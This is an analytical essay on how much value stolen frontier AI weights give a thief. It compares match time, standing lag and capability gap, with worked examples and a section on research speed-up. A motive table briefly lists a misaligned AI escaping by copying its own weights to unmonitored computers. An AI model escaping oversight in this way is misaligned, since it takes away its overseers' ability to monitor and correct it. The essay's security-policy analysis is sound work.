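# Matching a past frontier AI model and closing the gap to the moving frontier: which one limits the value of stolen weights

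## Three ways to say how far behind a follower is

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training a model is very expensive, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep their weights secret, and security researchers have begun to ask what a rival company or a foreign state would gain by stealing them.

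The answer depends partly on how far behind the thief already is, which is usually measured in months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. People use figures like this both for how long the thief would need to build a model as good as the one it stole and for how long ago the leader was where the thief is now. These two lengths of time can differ, sometimes by a lot.

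The frontier is the highest AI capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is a developer that trails the leader and might steal from it.

### What a thief gets, and what it would have had anyway

RAND's study of how to protect weights (2024) cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing such a model needs that computing power, plus the training data and the algorithmic know-how. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able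 to infer it from the weights. The prices are old and the models long overtaken, but people worry about theft because running a model costs so much less than making one.

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights is also free of the developer's control. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. Whoever holds the weights can also strip out the model's guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Open-weight models give a fair idea of what a thief could do, since anyone can download, run and modify their weights. Closed-weight models have private weights, and users can reach them only through an interface that the developer controls. Both definitions follow *How Far Behind the Frontier are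 Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Researchers often use the best open-weight model to represent "the follower", partly because outsiders can test it. A better reason is that any follower can download it, so anyone who might steal weights already has access to a model at least that good.

That floor matters because a theft only changes something if the thief would otherwise have lacked what was stolen. RAND leaves already-public models out of its study because nobody gains from guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. The same reasoning applies in part to a model that the follower does not have yet but soon will. The theft adds the difference between what the follower has with the stolen file and the counterfactual, meaning what it would have had, and when, without the theft. The baseline is therefore the follower's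 own progress. A baseline of zero would count everything the stolen model can do as a gain from the theft, including what the follower's own models could already do.

A case from 2026 illustrates the baseline, although nobody stole anything in it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that this was meant to give those defenders a head start until malicious actors had similarly capable models. Five months after the announcement, they judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was such a model. A thief who had taken Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement would have had that hacking ability about five months before it could download something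 similar for free. The lead may have been somewhat longer, since "similar" is a loose word and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier was six to seven months earlier.

### A scale for capability

Judging whether one model matches another requires a scale. A single benchmark, or standard set of test questions and tasks, is an awkward scale because it covers a narrow range of difficulty, strong models soon score near 100% on it, and different models have been tested on different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to combine many benchmarks into a single score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

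 The mathematics is older. It is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

In the version that Epoch AI uses, a model with capability C, facing a benchmark with difficulty b and slope a, has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − b))).

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model's expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Between an ECI of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from models' benchmark scores, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

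The choice of 130 and 150 is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In principle a ten-point difference is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that horizon. By that rule of thumb, a gap of eight points is about a threefold difference in task length. That is a gap of about 20 minutes if the follower manages ten-minute tasks, and about 20 hours if it manages ten-hour tasks.

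The index is useful here because estimated capabilities rise roughly in a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates. The line has become steeper, with frontier models gaining around 15 points a year since April 2024, but a straight line is a decent first approximation over a year or two.

### Match time, standing lag and capability gap

Let F(t) be the leader's level on date t and G(t) the follower's, both in points on a capability scale.

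**Capability gap** is the difference between the two on a given date: D(t) = F(t) − G(t). Its unit is points, not months.

**Match time** is measured for a particular model. If the leader first has the model on date s, the match time M(s) is the time from s until the follower, by its own means, has a model at least as capable. In symbols, M(s) is the smallest m for which G(s + m) ≥ F(s).

**Standing lag** at date t is how long before t the leader was at the level the follower has at t. It is the L(t) for which F(t − L(t)) = G(t).

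*how far do open weights trail the frontier* plots the running-best ECI of closed models and of open-weight models as two rising curves, and reads the lag as the horizontal distance between them. The capability gap is the vertical distance between the curves at today's date. The match time of the leader's current model is the horizontal distance from today's point on the leader's curve forward to where the follower's curve will reach the same height. The standing lag is the horizontal distance from today's point on the follower's curve back to where the leader's curve reached that height.

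Now suppose both developers move at steady speeds, the leader at f points a year and the follower at g, with a gap of D today. The follower reaches the leader's present level after a time m that satisfies G(0) + g·m = F(0), so

match time = D/g.

The leader stood at the follower's present level a time l ago, where F(0) − f·l = G(0), so

standing lag = D/f.

The two agree only when f = g. With a gap of eight points and both developers improving by 15 points a year, each comes to 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months. The table keeps the gap at eight points and varies the speeds. Its figures are illustrative, not measured.

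| Leader's speed (points a year) | Follower's speed (points a year) | Match time (months) | Standing lag (months) | Gap a year later (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8 |
| 15 | 10 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 13 |
| 15 | 20 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 3 |
| 30 | 15 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 23 |

The standing lag is the same in the first three rows, but one follower is staying the same distance behind, one is falling further behind, and one has nearly caught up a year later. The gap grows fastest in the last row, even though the standing lag there is just 3.2 months. That lag is short only because the leader gained its last eight points so quickly.

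Real speeds vary, but the same reasoning applies. Match time is how long the follower will take to cover the gap D, so it depends on the follower's *future* speed. Standing lag is how long the leader took to cover D, so it depends on the leader's *past* speed. What the leader does after today therefore affects the match time of today's model only if it changes how fast the follower moves, and what the follower does after today cannot change today's standing lag.

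Measured values are close to those from the formula. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) and four months. The four-month figure uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months, close to the 6.4 above.

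### Looking forward and looking back

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores. The releases were about 4.3 months apart, but that interval could describe how far behind DeepSeek was in September or in January.

If the gap is filed under September, it is a match time, which is how long an open model will take to equal today's best closed model. If it is filed under January, it is a standing lag, which is how long ago closed models were at the level of today's best open model. For smooth curves, a model's match time exactly equals the standing lag on the day the follower matches it, or M(s) = L(s + M(s)). In the second row of the table, the standing lag is 6.4 months today and will have grown to 9.6 months by the day the follower matches today's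 leading model, so that model's match time is 9.6 months.

Only the backward question can be answered today, because the forward one needs a future date. Averaging the match times of recent models that followers have already matched gives too low a figure, because it includes only models matched quickly and leaves out those still unmatched. This bias is greatest for the most recent models. Dating each interval by the day the follower matches the model avoids the bias and allows a fair comparison of this year's figure with last year's.

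However, a backward-looking figure doesn't cover models that no follower has matched yet, and those are the ones worth stealing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this limitation explicit. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis, a composite score similar in purpose to the ECI. That matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. By then the closed frontier model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months measure how long open developers took to reach 51. Estimating how long they would take to reach 60 requires assuming a speed for the follower. A follower can keep matching old models without ever closing the gap to the frontier, which Interconnects calls "perpetual catch-up".

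### Releases come in steps

Developers' public progress comes mostly from separate model releases. Between a follower's releases, its standing lag grows by one day every day.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a follower releases a model every three months, each time matching a leader's model that is four months old. Its standing lag is four months on release day, rises to seven just before the next release, and averages 5.5 over all days. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore report different lags, depending on whether they plot only release days or average over the calendar. For example, yaroslavvb takes the release-day figure, while Epoch goes through the period day by day.

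The steps also affect match time. If the leader in this example improves smoothly, the model it had exactly four months before a follower's release has a match time of four months. A slightly better model from a day later isn't matched until the follower's next release, so its match time is almost seven months. The time a thief saves could therefore differ by three months between two nearly identical models, only because of when they fall in the follower's release schedule.

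*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a real example. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model first reached its score. By 3 December the unchanged model was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, was 175 days behind at release and 177 two days later. Ergo is therefore 111 days further behind than Kimi when each is measured on its own release day, but 84 days further behind when both are measured on 3 December.

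When the leader's releases are far apart, match time and standing lag on the follower's release day are only roughly equal, and the standing lag tends to be shorter. Suppose the leader releases a model at 140 points on 1 January and one at 150 on 1 April, and the follower, previously below 140, releases one at 145 on 1 June. The leader first passed 145 on 1 April, so the usual method gives a standing lag of two months. But the follower has only now matched the January model, so the match time for that model is five months.

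All these figures measure the time between public releases, but a thief takes a model from inside the company, possibly before the public has heard of it. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch notes that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models. Match time, as defined above, starts when the leader has the model and ends when the follower has its equal. Calculating it from public dates requires adding the time the leader kept its model in house and subtracting the time the follower did, and outsiders rarely know either. For example, if the releases are four months apart, and the leader waited two months to release its model and the follower one, the match time is five months.

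## Two views of what limits the value of stolen weights

People who write about weight theft disagree about which of these measures matters to the thief. Some hold the match-time view, that match time sets the limit because a stolen model is worth having only until the follower would have built its equal anyway. Others hold the moving-frontier view, that the distance to the leader's current model is what matters because the stolen model never improves while the leader keeps building better ones.

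### The case for match time

Suppose a thief's own engineers would have needed six more months to match the model it stole. After those six months, the theft no longer makes a difference. The leader may have a far better model by then, but the thief would have lacked that model with or without the theft.

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists the reasons an attacker might have. He wrote the post in little more than an hour and calls it hasty, but the list is useful because people tend to talk about theft as if every thief wanted the same thing. The last column below is not from his post and gives a tentative view of what would limit the gain in each case.

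| Motive | Banerjee's assessment | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to the model online | Unprofitable: a state such as Russia couldn't match the developer's costs, and the developer could release something better | The developer's lower costs, and its next model |
| Learn how the developer trains its models | Weights reveal the architecture and little else, unless training put the developer's own secrets into them | Neither measure |
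| Remove the guardrails and misuse the model | Possible uses include mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development | Match time for the capability in question |
| Sell the file to another state | A buyer might pay $100 million or more, but he doubts the file is worth much | The buyer's match time |
| Get a model before its public release | "Decent value" if the model speeds up AI research | Mostly the research speed-up |
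| Publish the weights for ideological reasons | Unlikely for a state, because of the diplomatic cost | Match time for open-weight developers |
| Escape, where the model itself is the thief | A misaligned AI might copy itself to computers that nobody monitors | Neither measure |

Banerjee's remark about open models concerns resale. He argues that if these models are just a couple of months behind the frontier, frontier weights aren't that valuable on the margin. A government that is offered a stolen model for $100 million could wait two months and download something similar for free. He doesn't extend the point to other motives, but it applies to some of them, since a thief who wants the model for its own use can also wait.

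Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, rely on the same premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They argue that adversaries, especially states, can match frontier capabilities within months, so trying to keep a capability scarce delays them by a few months at most. They would rather put the effort into making hospitals, power grids and other weak targets harder to attack. Their argument is against government restrictions on what AI companies may release, and they don't discuss whether companies should secure their weights.

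In January 2025 the US government wrote a version of this reasoning into law, when the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, initially those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold would therefore have risen as developers published better open-weight models. In effect, the government would have stopped controlling a closed model's weights once an open-weight model matched it, although the rule compared training computation, not capabilities. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

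*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, also depends on this point. In the story, China steals the weights of one American model, Agent-2, but not those of its successors. A reader objected that a determined state was unlikely to stop there. One of the scenario's writers replied that the choice had been a toss-up, and gave two main reasons for including only one theft. After the first theft, the leading company and the US government could quickly and cheaply make a second much harder and slower. And China is only two to three months behind through 2027, so the gain from a second theft wouldn't justify the extra effort and time. Someone else who had commented on a draft of the scenario thought China probably would have stolen the full weights again.

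Arguments of this kind depend on the match time, which is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's current level. But "two months behind" usually describes a standing lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The lag is shorter than the match time when the leader is moving faster than the follower. If the leader is twice as fast, someone who reasons from the lag will think the theft saves half as much time as it does. The leader in *AI 2027* speeds up a great deal, so the writer's figure may have this problem.

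### The case for the moving frontier

A stolen model reflects the developer's progress only up to the theft. The developer still has its staff, its chips and a half-trained successor, so the thief catches up on the day of the theft and then starts falling behind again. In a contest between companies or states, a model's absolute level matters less than how it compares with what the other side has, so a thief with last spring's best model can still lose to a rival with this autumn's.

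Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a follower can keep reaching old milestones without getting closer to the leader. As chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it (the "access effect"). The same improvements also give every developer, including the biggest spenders, more performance for its budget (the "performance effect"). In their illustration, a large investor reaches "Capability X" first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and an individual later still. By the time the others reach X, the large investor is well past it. The model is theoretical and its curves aren't fitted to data, but it shows why someone can accept that capabilities spread quickly and still expect the leader to stay ahead.

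Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a clear example of an AI developer treating this distance as the thing to protect. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and wants the US and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It objects to the word "race", which suggests a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. If that is right, a follower that matches this year's model has not settled the contest. Anthropic also argues that a government whose model becomes newly capable at autonomous targeting or at finding software vulnerabilities could put that ability to military use within weeks, so even a short lead would be usable.

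Anthropic sells frontier models and is asking for tighter controls on its Chinese competitors' chips, so it has a commercial interest in this view. It also uses match time to describe the benefits of a large lead. In its favourable scenario, China doesn't reach capabilities similar to those of 2028's new American models until 2029 or 2030.

American officials and advisers usually describe the national lead as a distance too. David Sacks, as White House AI czar, put China three to six months behind, according to TweakTown's *White House AI czar says China is only 3-6 months behind*. Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, said the general estimate had been about seven months, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips and wants to sell more of them in China, said China was "nanoseconds"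 behind, according to Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race*. None of these figures refers to a particular model that China has to match. The Washington Examiner also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, who predicts that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the century, which would mean that the second-best model isn't worth much, however good it is.

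All this assumes that the follower wants to be in front. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that it would be a mistake to assume that China shares America's fixation on the cutting edge. American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, he said, while China is trying to maximize reach with free models that are good enough for many uses. He noted that China blocks American AI services and, as of April 2026, hadn't bought any of the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. He estimates that China is half a year behind, and that gap might not trouble a government with those priorities very much.

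Lohn thinks China had limited motives for stealing AI until recently, but he doesn't conclude that the weights are safe. He thinks those motives are growing because leading models have begun to provide a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. A state can want that advantage even if it doesn't care whether its models are the best in the world.

### One theft, measured both ways

The eight-point example lets us compare the two views. Suppose the leader is at 160 and the follower at 152, and assume each gains 15 points a year. The follower steals the leader's best model on day zero and can run it immediately, but doesn't use it to speed up its own research.

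| Months after the theft | Leader's best | Follower's own best | Stolen model | Gain from the theft (points) | Capability gap (points) | Standing lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 152 | 160 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 164 | 156 | 160 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 6.4 | 168 | 160 | 160 | 0 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 9.6 | 172 | 164 | 160 | 0 | 8 | 6.4 |

The gap and the lag in the table compare the leader with the best model the follower has, stolen or not.

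The direct gain is how far the stolen model is above the follower's own. It starts at eight points and shrinks steadily to zero after 6.4 months. On a graph it is a triangle whose height is the capability gap on the day of the theft and whose length is the match time. Its area is

½ × gap × match time = ½ × 8 points × 0.53 years ≈ 2.1 point-years,

where a point-year is one extra point of capability for one year. Match time is itself the gap D divided by the follower's speed g, so the area can also be written as D²/(2g). Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the direct gain, because the stolen model is twice as far above the follower's own and stays ahead for twice as long.

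Delay reduces the gain for the same reason. If the thief takes 3.2 months to get the file out, half the match time has passed and the thief's own model has made up four of the eight points. The remaining triangle is half as high and half as long, so the gain falls by three quarters, to about 0.5 point-years. In *AI 2027*, the leader cuts off many of the fast internet connections out of its datacentres, after which copying out its next model would take more than three months. A thief with a match time of two or three months would have built its own equivalent before the copy was complete.

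The moving-frontier view emphasises the standing lag. The lag falls from 6.4 months to zero on the day of the theft, then grows by a month every month until it is back at 6.4, when the follower's own work catches up with the stolen model. From then on, the follower is exactly as far behind as if it had stolen nothing. Over those 6.4 months the lag averages 3.2 months, half what it would have been without the theft.

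The two descriptions are equivalent. Without the theft, the capability gap would have stayed at eight points. With it, the gap is zero at first, four points after 3.2 months, and eight after 6.4. The theft therefore narrows the gap by eight points, then four, then none, the same as the direct gain at each time. This equivalence holds whatever the speeds of progress, because the leader's level appears in both gaps and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

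For example, suppose the leader speeds up to 30 points a year just after the theft, while the follower continues at 15. After 3.2 months the leader is at 168. The thief is eight points behind with the stolen model and would have been 12 behind without it. The theft still adds four points on that day and 2.1 point-years in total. Someone who holds the moving-frontier view therefore has no reason to dispute how many points a theft adds. The two sides disagree about what those points are worth, and whether moving from 12 points behind to eight is as useful as moving from eight to four.

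The area also grows with the lead, so a larger lead makes theft more attractive. If the follower gains 15 points a year, Anthropic's target of a 12-month lead equals 15 points, and stealing the leader's best model adds 7.5 point-years. With a 24-month lead, it adds 30, about 14 times as much as in the original example. A match time of 2.5 months, the middle of the *AI 2027* writer's range, gives only about 0.3 point-years at the same rate of progress. The faster progress in the scenario would raise that figure, but the small gain helps explain why the writer thought a second theft might not be worth the trouble. A government that widens its lead should also spend more on guarding weights, since each theft would undo more of its work.

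### Stealing every three months

The objection that stolen weights go out of date is much weaker if the follower can keep stealing new ones. If it steals the leader's best model every three months, its standing lag grows to three months between thefts and returns to zero with each one, though it never gets ahead. The lag averages 1.5 months, compared with 6.4 without theft. The capability gap averages about 1.9 points, compared with eight without theft, and never exceeds 3.75.

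The second theft adds only about 1.5 point-years, compared with 2.1 for the first, because the follower still has the first stolen model, which is 4.25 points better than anything it has built itself. Each later theft also adds about 1.5. If the thefts were at least 6.4 months apart, each would add the full 2.1, but the follower would spend more of its time far behind. Each theft is therefore worth less under the match-time calculation when thefts are frequent, while on the moving-frontier view frequent thefts are especially useful because they keep the follower close to the leader.

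It is uncertain how many thefts are realistic. Banerjee suggests in a footnote that attackers might have "one chance", because AI companies would greatly tighten their security after losing a model. He adds that he wouldn't be surprised if attackers had many chances, since security is hard. A company also has no particular reason to tighten its security if it doesn't notice the theft.

A thief that expects only one chance should use it soon after the leader has made a large jump, because models improve in steps. If progress were perfectly smooth and both sides moved at the same speed, the timing wouldn't matter. A thief that wants a specific capability should wait until the leader has it, because an earlier theft would use up the chance on a model without that capability.

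### Thresholds

The leader's later progress doesn't matter if the thief only needs a model good enough for some task. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A model that can help a novice engineer smallpox can still do so after a better model comes out. Reaching a given level also gets much cheaper once someone has first done it, so the number of people with access to it keeps growing.

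For uses like these, a theft matters because it lets the thief cross the threshold sooner. In the worked example, the follower starts at 152 and steals a model at 160. If the task requires 154, the follower would have got there on its own in 1.6 months, so the theft saves that much time. If the task requires 160, the theft saves 6.4 months. If it requires 150, the follower could already do it, and if it requires 162, the stolen model can't do it either. The theft can therefore save at most the stolen model's match time, and it will often save less.

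The time saved also depends on who the thief is. Toner is mainly concerned with terrorists, who can't train a frontier model and have to wait until something suitable is cheap and widely available. She estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A terrorist group that got hold of stolen weights, and had the hardware to run them, could gain far more time than a Chinese AI company would.

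No real threshold is a single number on the ECI. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an actor climbing a ladder that leads to harm. Every actor starts with some of the rungs, AI supplies others, and some may still be missing. An experienced state hacking team may need so little help from a model that its own models already suffice. A novice who wants to make a biological weapon may have a good enough model but still lack the materials, equipment and practical skill. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to intervene at these steps.

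Defenders can also limit the value of stolen weights. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which society can prepare. Lawfare applies the idea to hacking, where defenders can use the time to fix vulnerabilities and distribute the patches. A theft shortens or eliminates that time.

Suppose the leader builds a model with a new hacking ability, and defenders need five months to prepare for it. A follower with a match time of 6.4 months would be too late to attack unprepared defenders, but stealing the model on the first day would give it five months to do so. If defenders needed nine months, the follower would have 2.6 months without stealing anything, and theft would add 6.4 more. So theft adds either the match time or the time defenders need, whichever is shorter.

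Lohn gives reasons to expect defenders to be slow. AI can help write patches, but the hard part is installing them on systems that are difficult to shut down or that might crash after an update. Attackers can also study a published patch to work out the vulnerability it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If defenders often need longer than the match time, match time usually limits the extra exposure.

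### Relative strength

Toner mentions an objection to treating misuse as a matter of fixed thresholds. Defenders might use a frontier model to protect against anything weaker, so their lead over the attacker would be what matters. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Pilz and colleagues also think leaders could use their better models for defence, especially in cybersecurity, but they expect this to be harder in biology, because even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

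Where this kind of defence works, the leader's speed matters. Suppose defenders are safe as long as their best model is at least five points better than the attacker's. Before the theft they are eight points ahead. The theft reduces that lead to zero, and at 15 points a year the leader needs four months to get five points ahead again. At 30 points a year it needs two. The match time is 6.4 months in both cases, which is longer than the thief remains dangerous. The gap before the theft also matters. If defenders had been only four points ahead, they would already have been unsafe, and the theft wouldn't have removed any protection.

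Some contests reward even a tiny advantage. Pilz and colleagues cite algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can exploit small market inefficiencies, and law, where the aim is to beat the other side's argument. In such a contest, a stolen model lets the thief match the leader only until the leader starts using a better one, which might happen within weeks.

At the other extreme, some tasks have a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further progress has made little practical difference. Once a follower has a model that does such a task about as well as anyone could want, the leader's advantage on the overall scale no longer matters for that task. Even rivals who care only about beating each other would then have no use for a model that does the task better.

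Many of the things states want from AI depend both on reaching a minimum level of capability and on how capable their rivals are. A hacking model, for example, has to be capable enough to find vulnerabilities, but its success also depends on how well the other side can find and fix them first. For these uses, the match time is the longest period in which the theft can directly help, and the leader may shorten that period by building more capable models.

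Neither measure limits how long the consequences last. A state that breaks into a network during a two-month window may keep its access long after its own models have caught up. Anthropic warns of this sort of harm when it says that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate further into critical American infrastructure. A short match time is a good reason not to pay $100 million for a model that will soon be free, but a weaker reason to think that the theft would do little harm, because an attacker that has already chosen its targets might need only a few weeks.

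## The view that research speed matters more than either measure

The eight-point example assumed that the thief doesn't use the stolen model for AI research. That is a strange assumption if the thief is an AI developer, because developers use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, and a better model should speed up this work. Some writers therefore think a stolen model's most valuable use is helping the thief build the next model. A model's research uplift is the factor by which it speeds up a developer's own AI research.

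Banerjee imagines a future "GPT-8" that OpenAI uses only internally, making the company's AI research five times as fast. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research fivefold, which he thinks would make it dramatically easier to overtake the leader.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a more alarming version in *Situational Awareness*. He fears that China might steal a model that can do an AI researcher's job just as American developers are about to use it for extremely rapid progress. China could then automate its own research even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. But in 2024 he thought that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for making it wouldn't help China much.

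### What the theft adds to the follower's own progress

A follower already gets some research uplift from its own models. Stealing a better model adds only the difference between that model's uplift and what the follower already gets, and only until the follower would have had an equally useful model anyway.

Suppose the follower would gain 15 points a year without help from AI. An uplift here multiplies the rate of progress, so an uplift of 2 would make it 30 points a year. ("Five times faster" sometimes means only that researchers do five times as much work, which doesn't necessarily make progress five times as fast.) The gap is eight points, as before.

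If the follower's own model gives an uplift of 1.1 and the stolen one gives 1.3, the theft raises the follower's progress from 16.5 to 19.5 points a year. The follower then needs 4.9 months to match the leader's model with its own, instead of 5.8. After 5.8 months the direct gain from the theft is over, but the follower's own best model is 1.5 points better than it would have been, and the follower keeps that gain of about a month's progress.

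Now make the uplifts 2 and 5. The match time is 3.2 months, and the stolen model cuts the time the follower needs to 1.3. After 3.2 months the follower is 12 points above where it would have been, which is more than the original gap. In general,

lasting gain = gap × (stolen model's uplift ÷ own model's uplift − 1).

| Own model's uplift | Stolen model's uplift | Match time (months) | Months saved | Lasting gain (points) |
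|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 32 |

With a stolen model that speeds up research fivefold, a follower gains 32 points if its own models are no use for research, but only two if its own model already provides a fourfold speedup.

However large the uplift, the months saved can't exceed the match time, because by then the follower could have started the same acceleration with its own model. But this limit is in months, and a month is worth more points when progress is fast. Aschenbrenner's worry depends on this. He thinks even a few months' lead in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give a decisive military advantage.

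None of this puts the thief ahead, because the leader has the same model and can use it in the same way. To overtake the leader, the thief needs a further advantage. Aschenbrenner suggests two: China may be able to build computing clusters faster than the US, and it may be less cautious.

This simple model leaves out compounding. Each better model the follower builds would raise its uplift a little, with or without the theft, which makes the theft less valuable at first. If the follower's own uplift climbs smoothly from 2 to 5 over the eight points, and continues to climb at the same rate afterwards, the theft saves about 0.8 months instead of 1.9. On the day the follower would have matched the stolen model on its own, it is nearly eight points ahead of where it would have been without the theft, instead of 12. But its progress is now accelerating, so being 0.8 months further along is worth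 more points every month.

### How much AI speeds up AI research today

People who use these models at work give very different estimates of how much the models help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a survey at Anthropic in which researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By October 2026, some Anthropic employees reported in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026).

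The same article reports a more useful figure, METR's estimate of how fast the models themselves were improving. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It estimated that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, it gave a range of 1.3 to 3. METR concluded that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

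The 1.9 figure may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where models may have improved more than elsewhere, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought its estimate might understate what is coming if AI takes over more of the research.

The gap between 12 and 1.9 isn't surprising. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slow parts of a process limit how much is gained by speeding up the others.

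Amdahl's law also makes it hard to use Anthropic's own index of AI-led research. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Even if Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people still spend time on the work it does lead.

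Other evidence from Anthropic also fits the view that AI mainly assists researchers. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to replacing its research scientists and engineers and didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. METR found in the autumn that researchers still used Claude mostly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

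METR's central figures imply an uplift of about 1.7, since AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. The baseline is a period when Anthropic already had some help from AI. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a follower. If a follower's own models give it half the leader's speed-up, the theft adds about two lasting points, or between one and four across METR's whole range of 1.3 to 3. If the follower's own models are useless for research, the theft adds nearly six points on METR's central figures.

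So at present the lasting gain is probably smaller than the eight points the thief gets on the first day, but it isn't negligible. A lead of two points adds up to two point-years after a year, about as much as the entire direct gain in the earlier example, and the total keeps growing after that.

### How quickly uplift rises with capability

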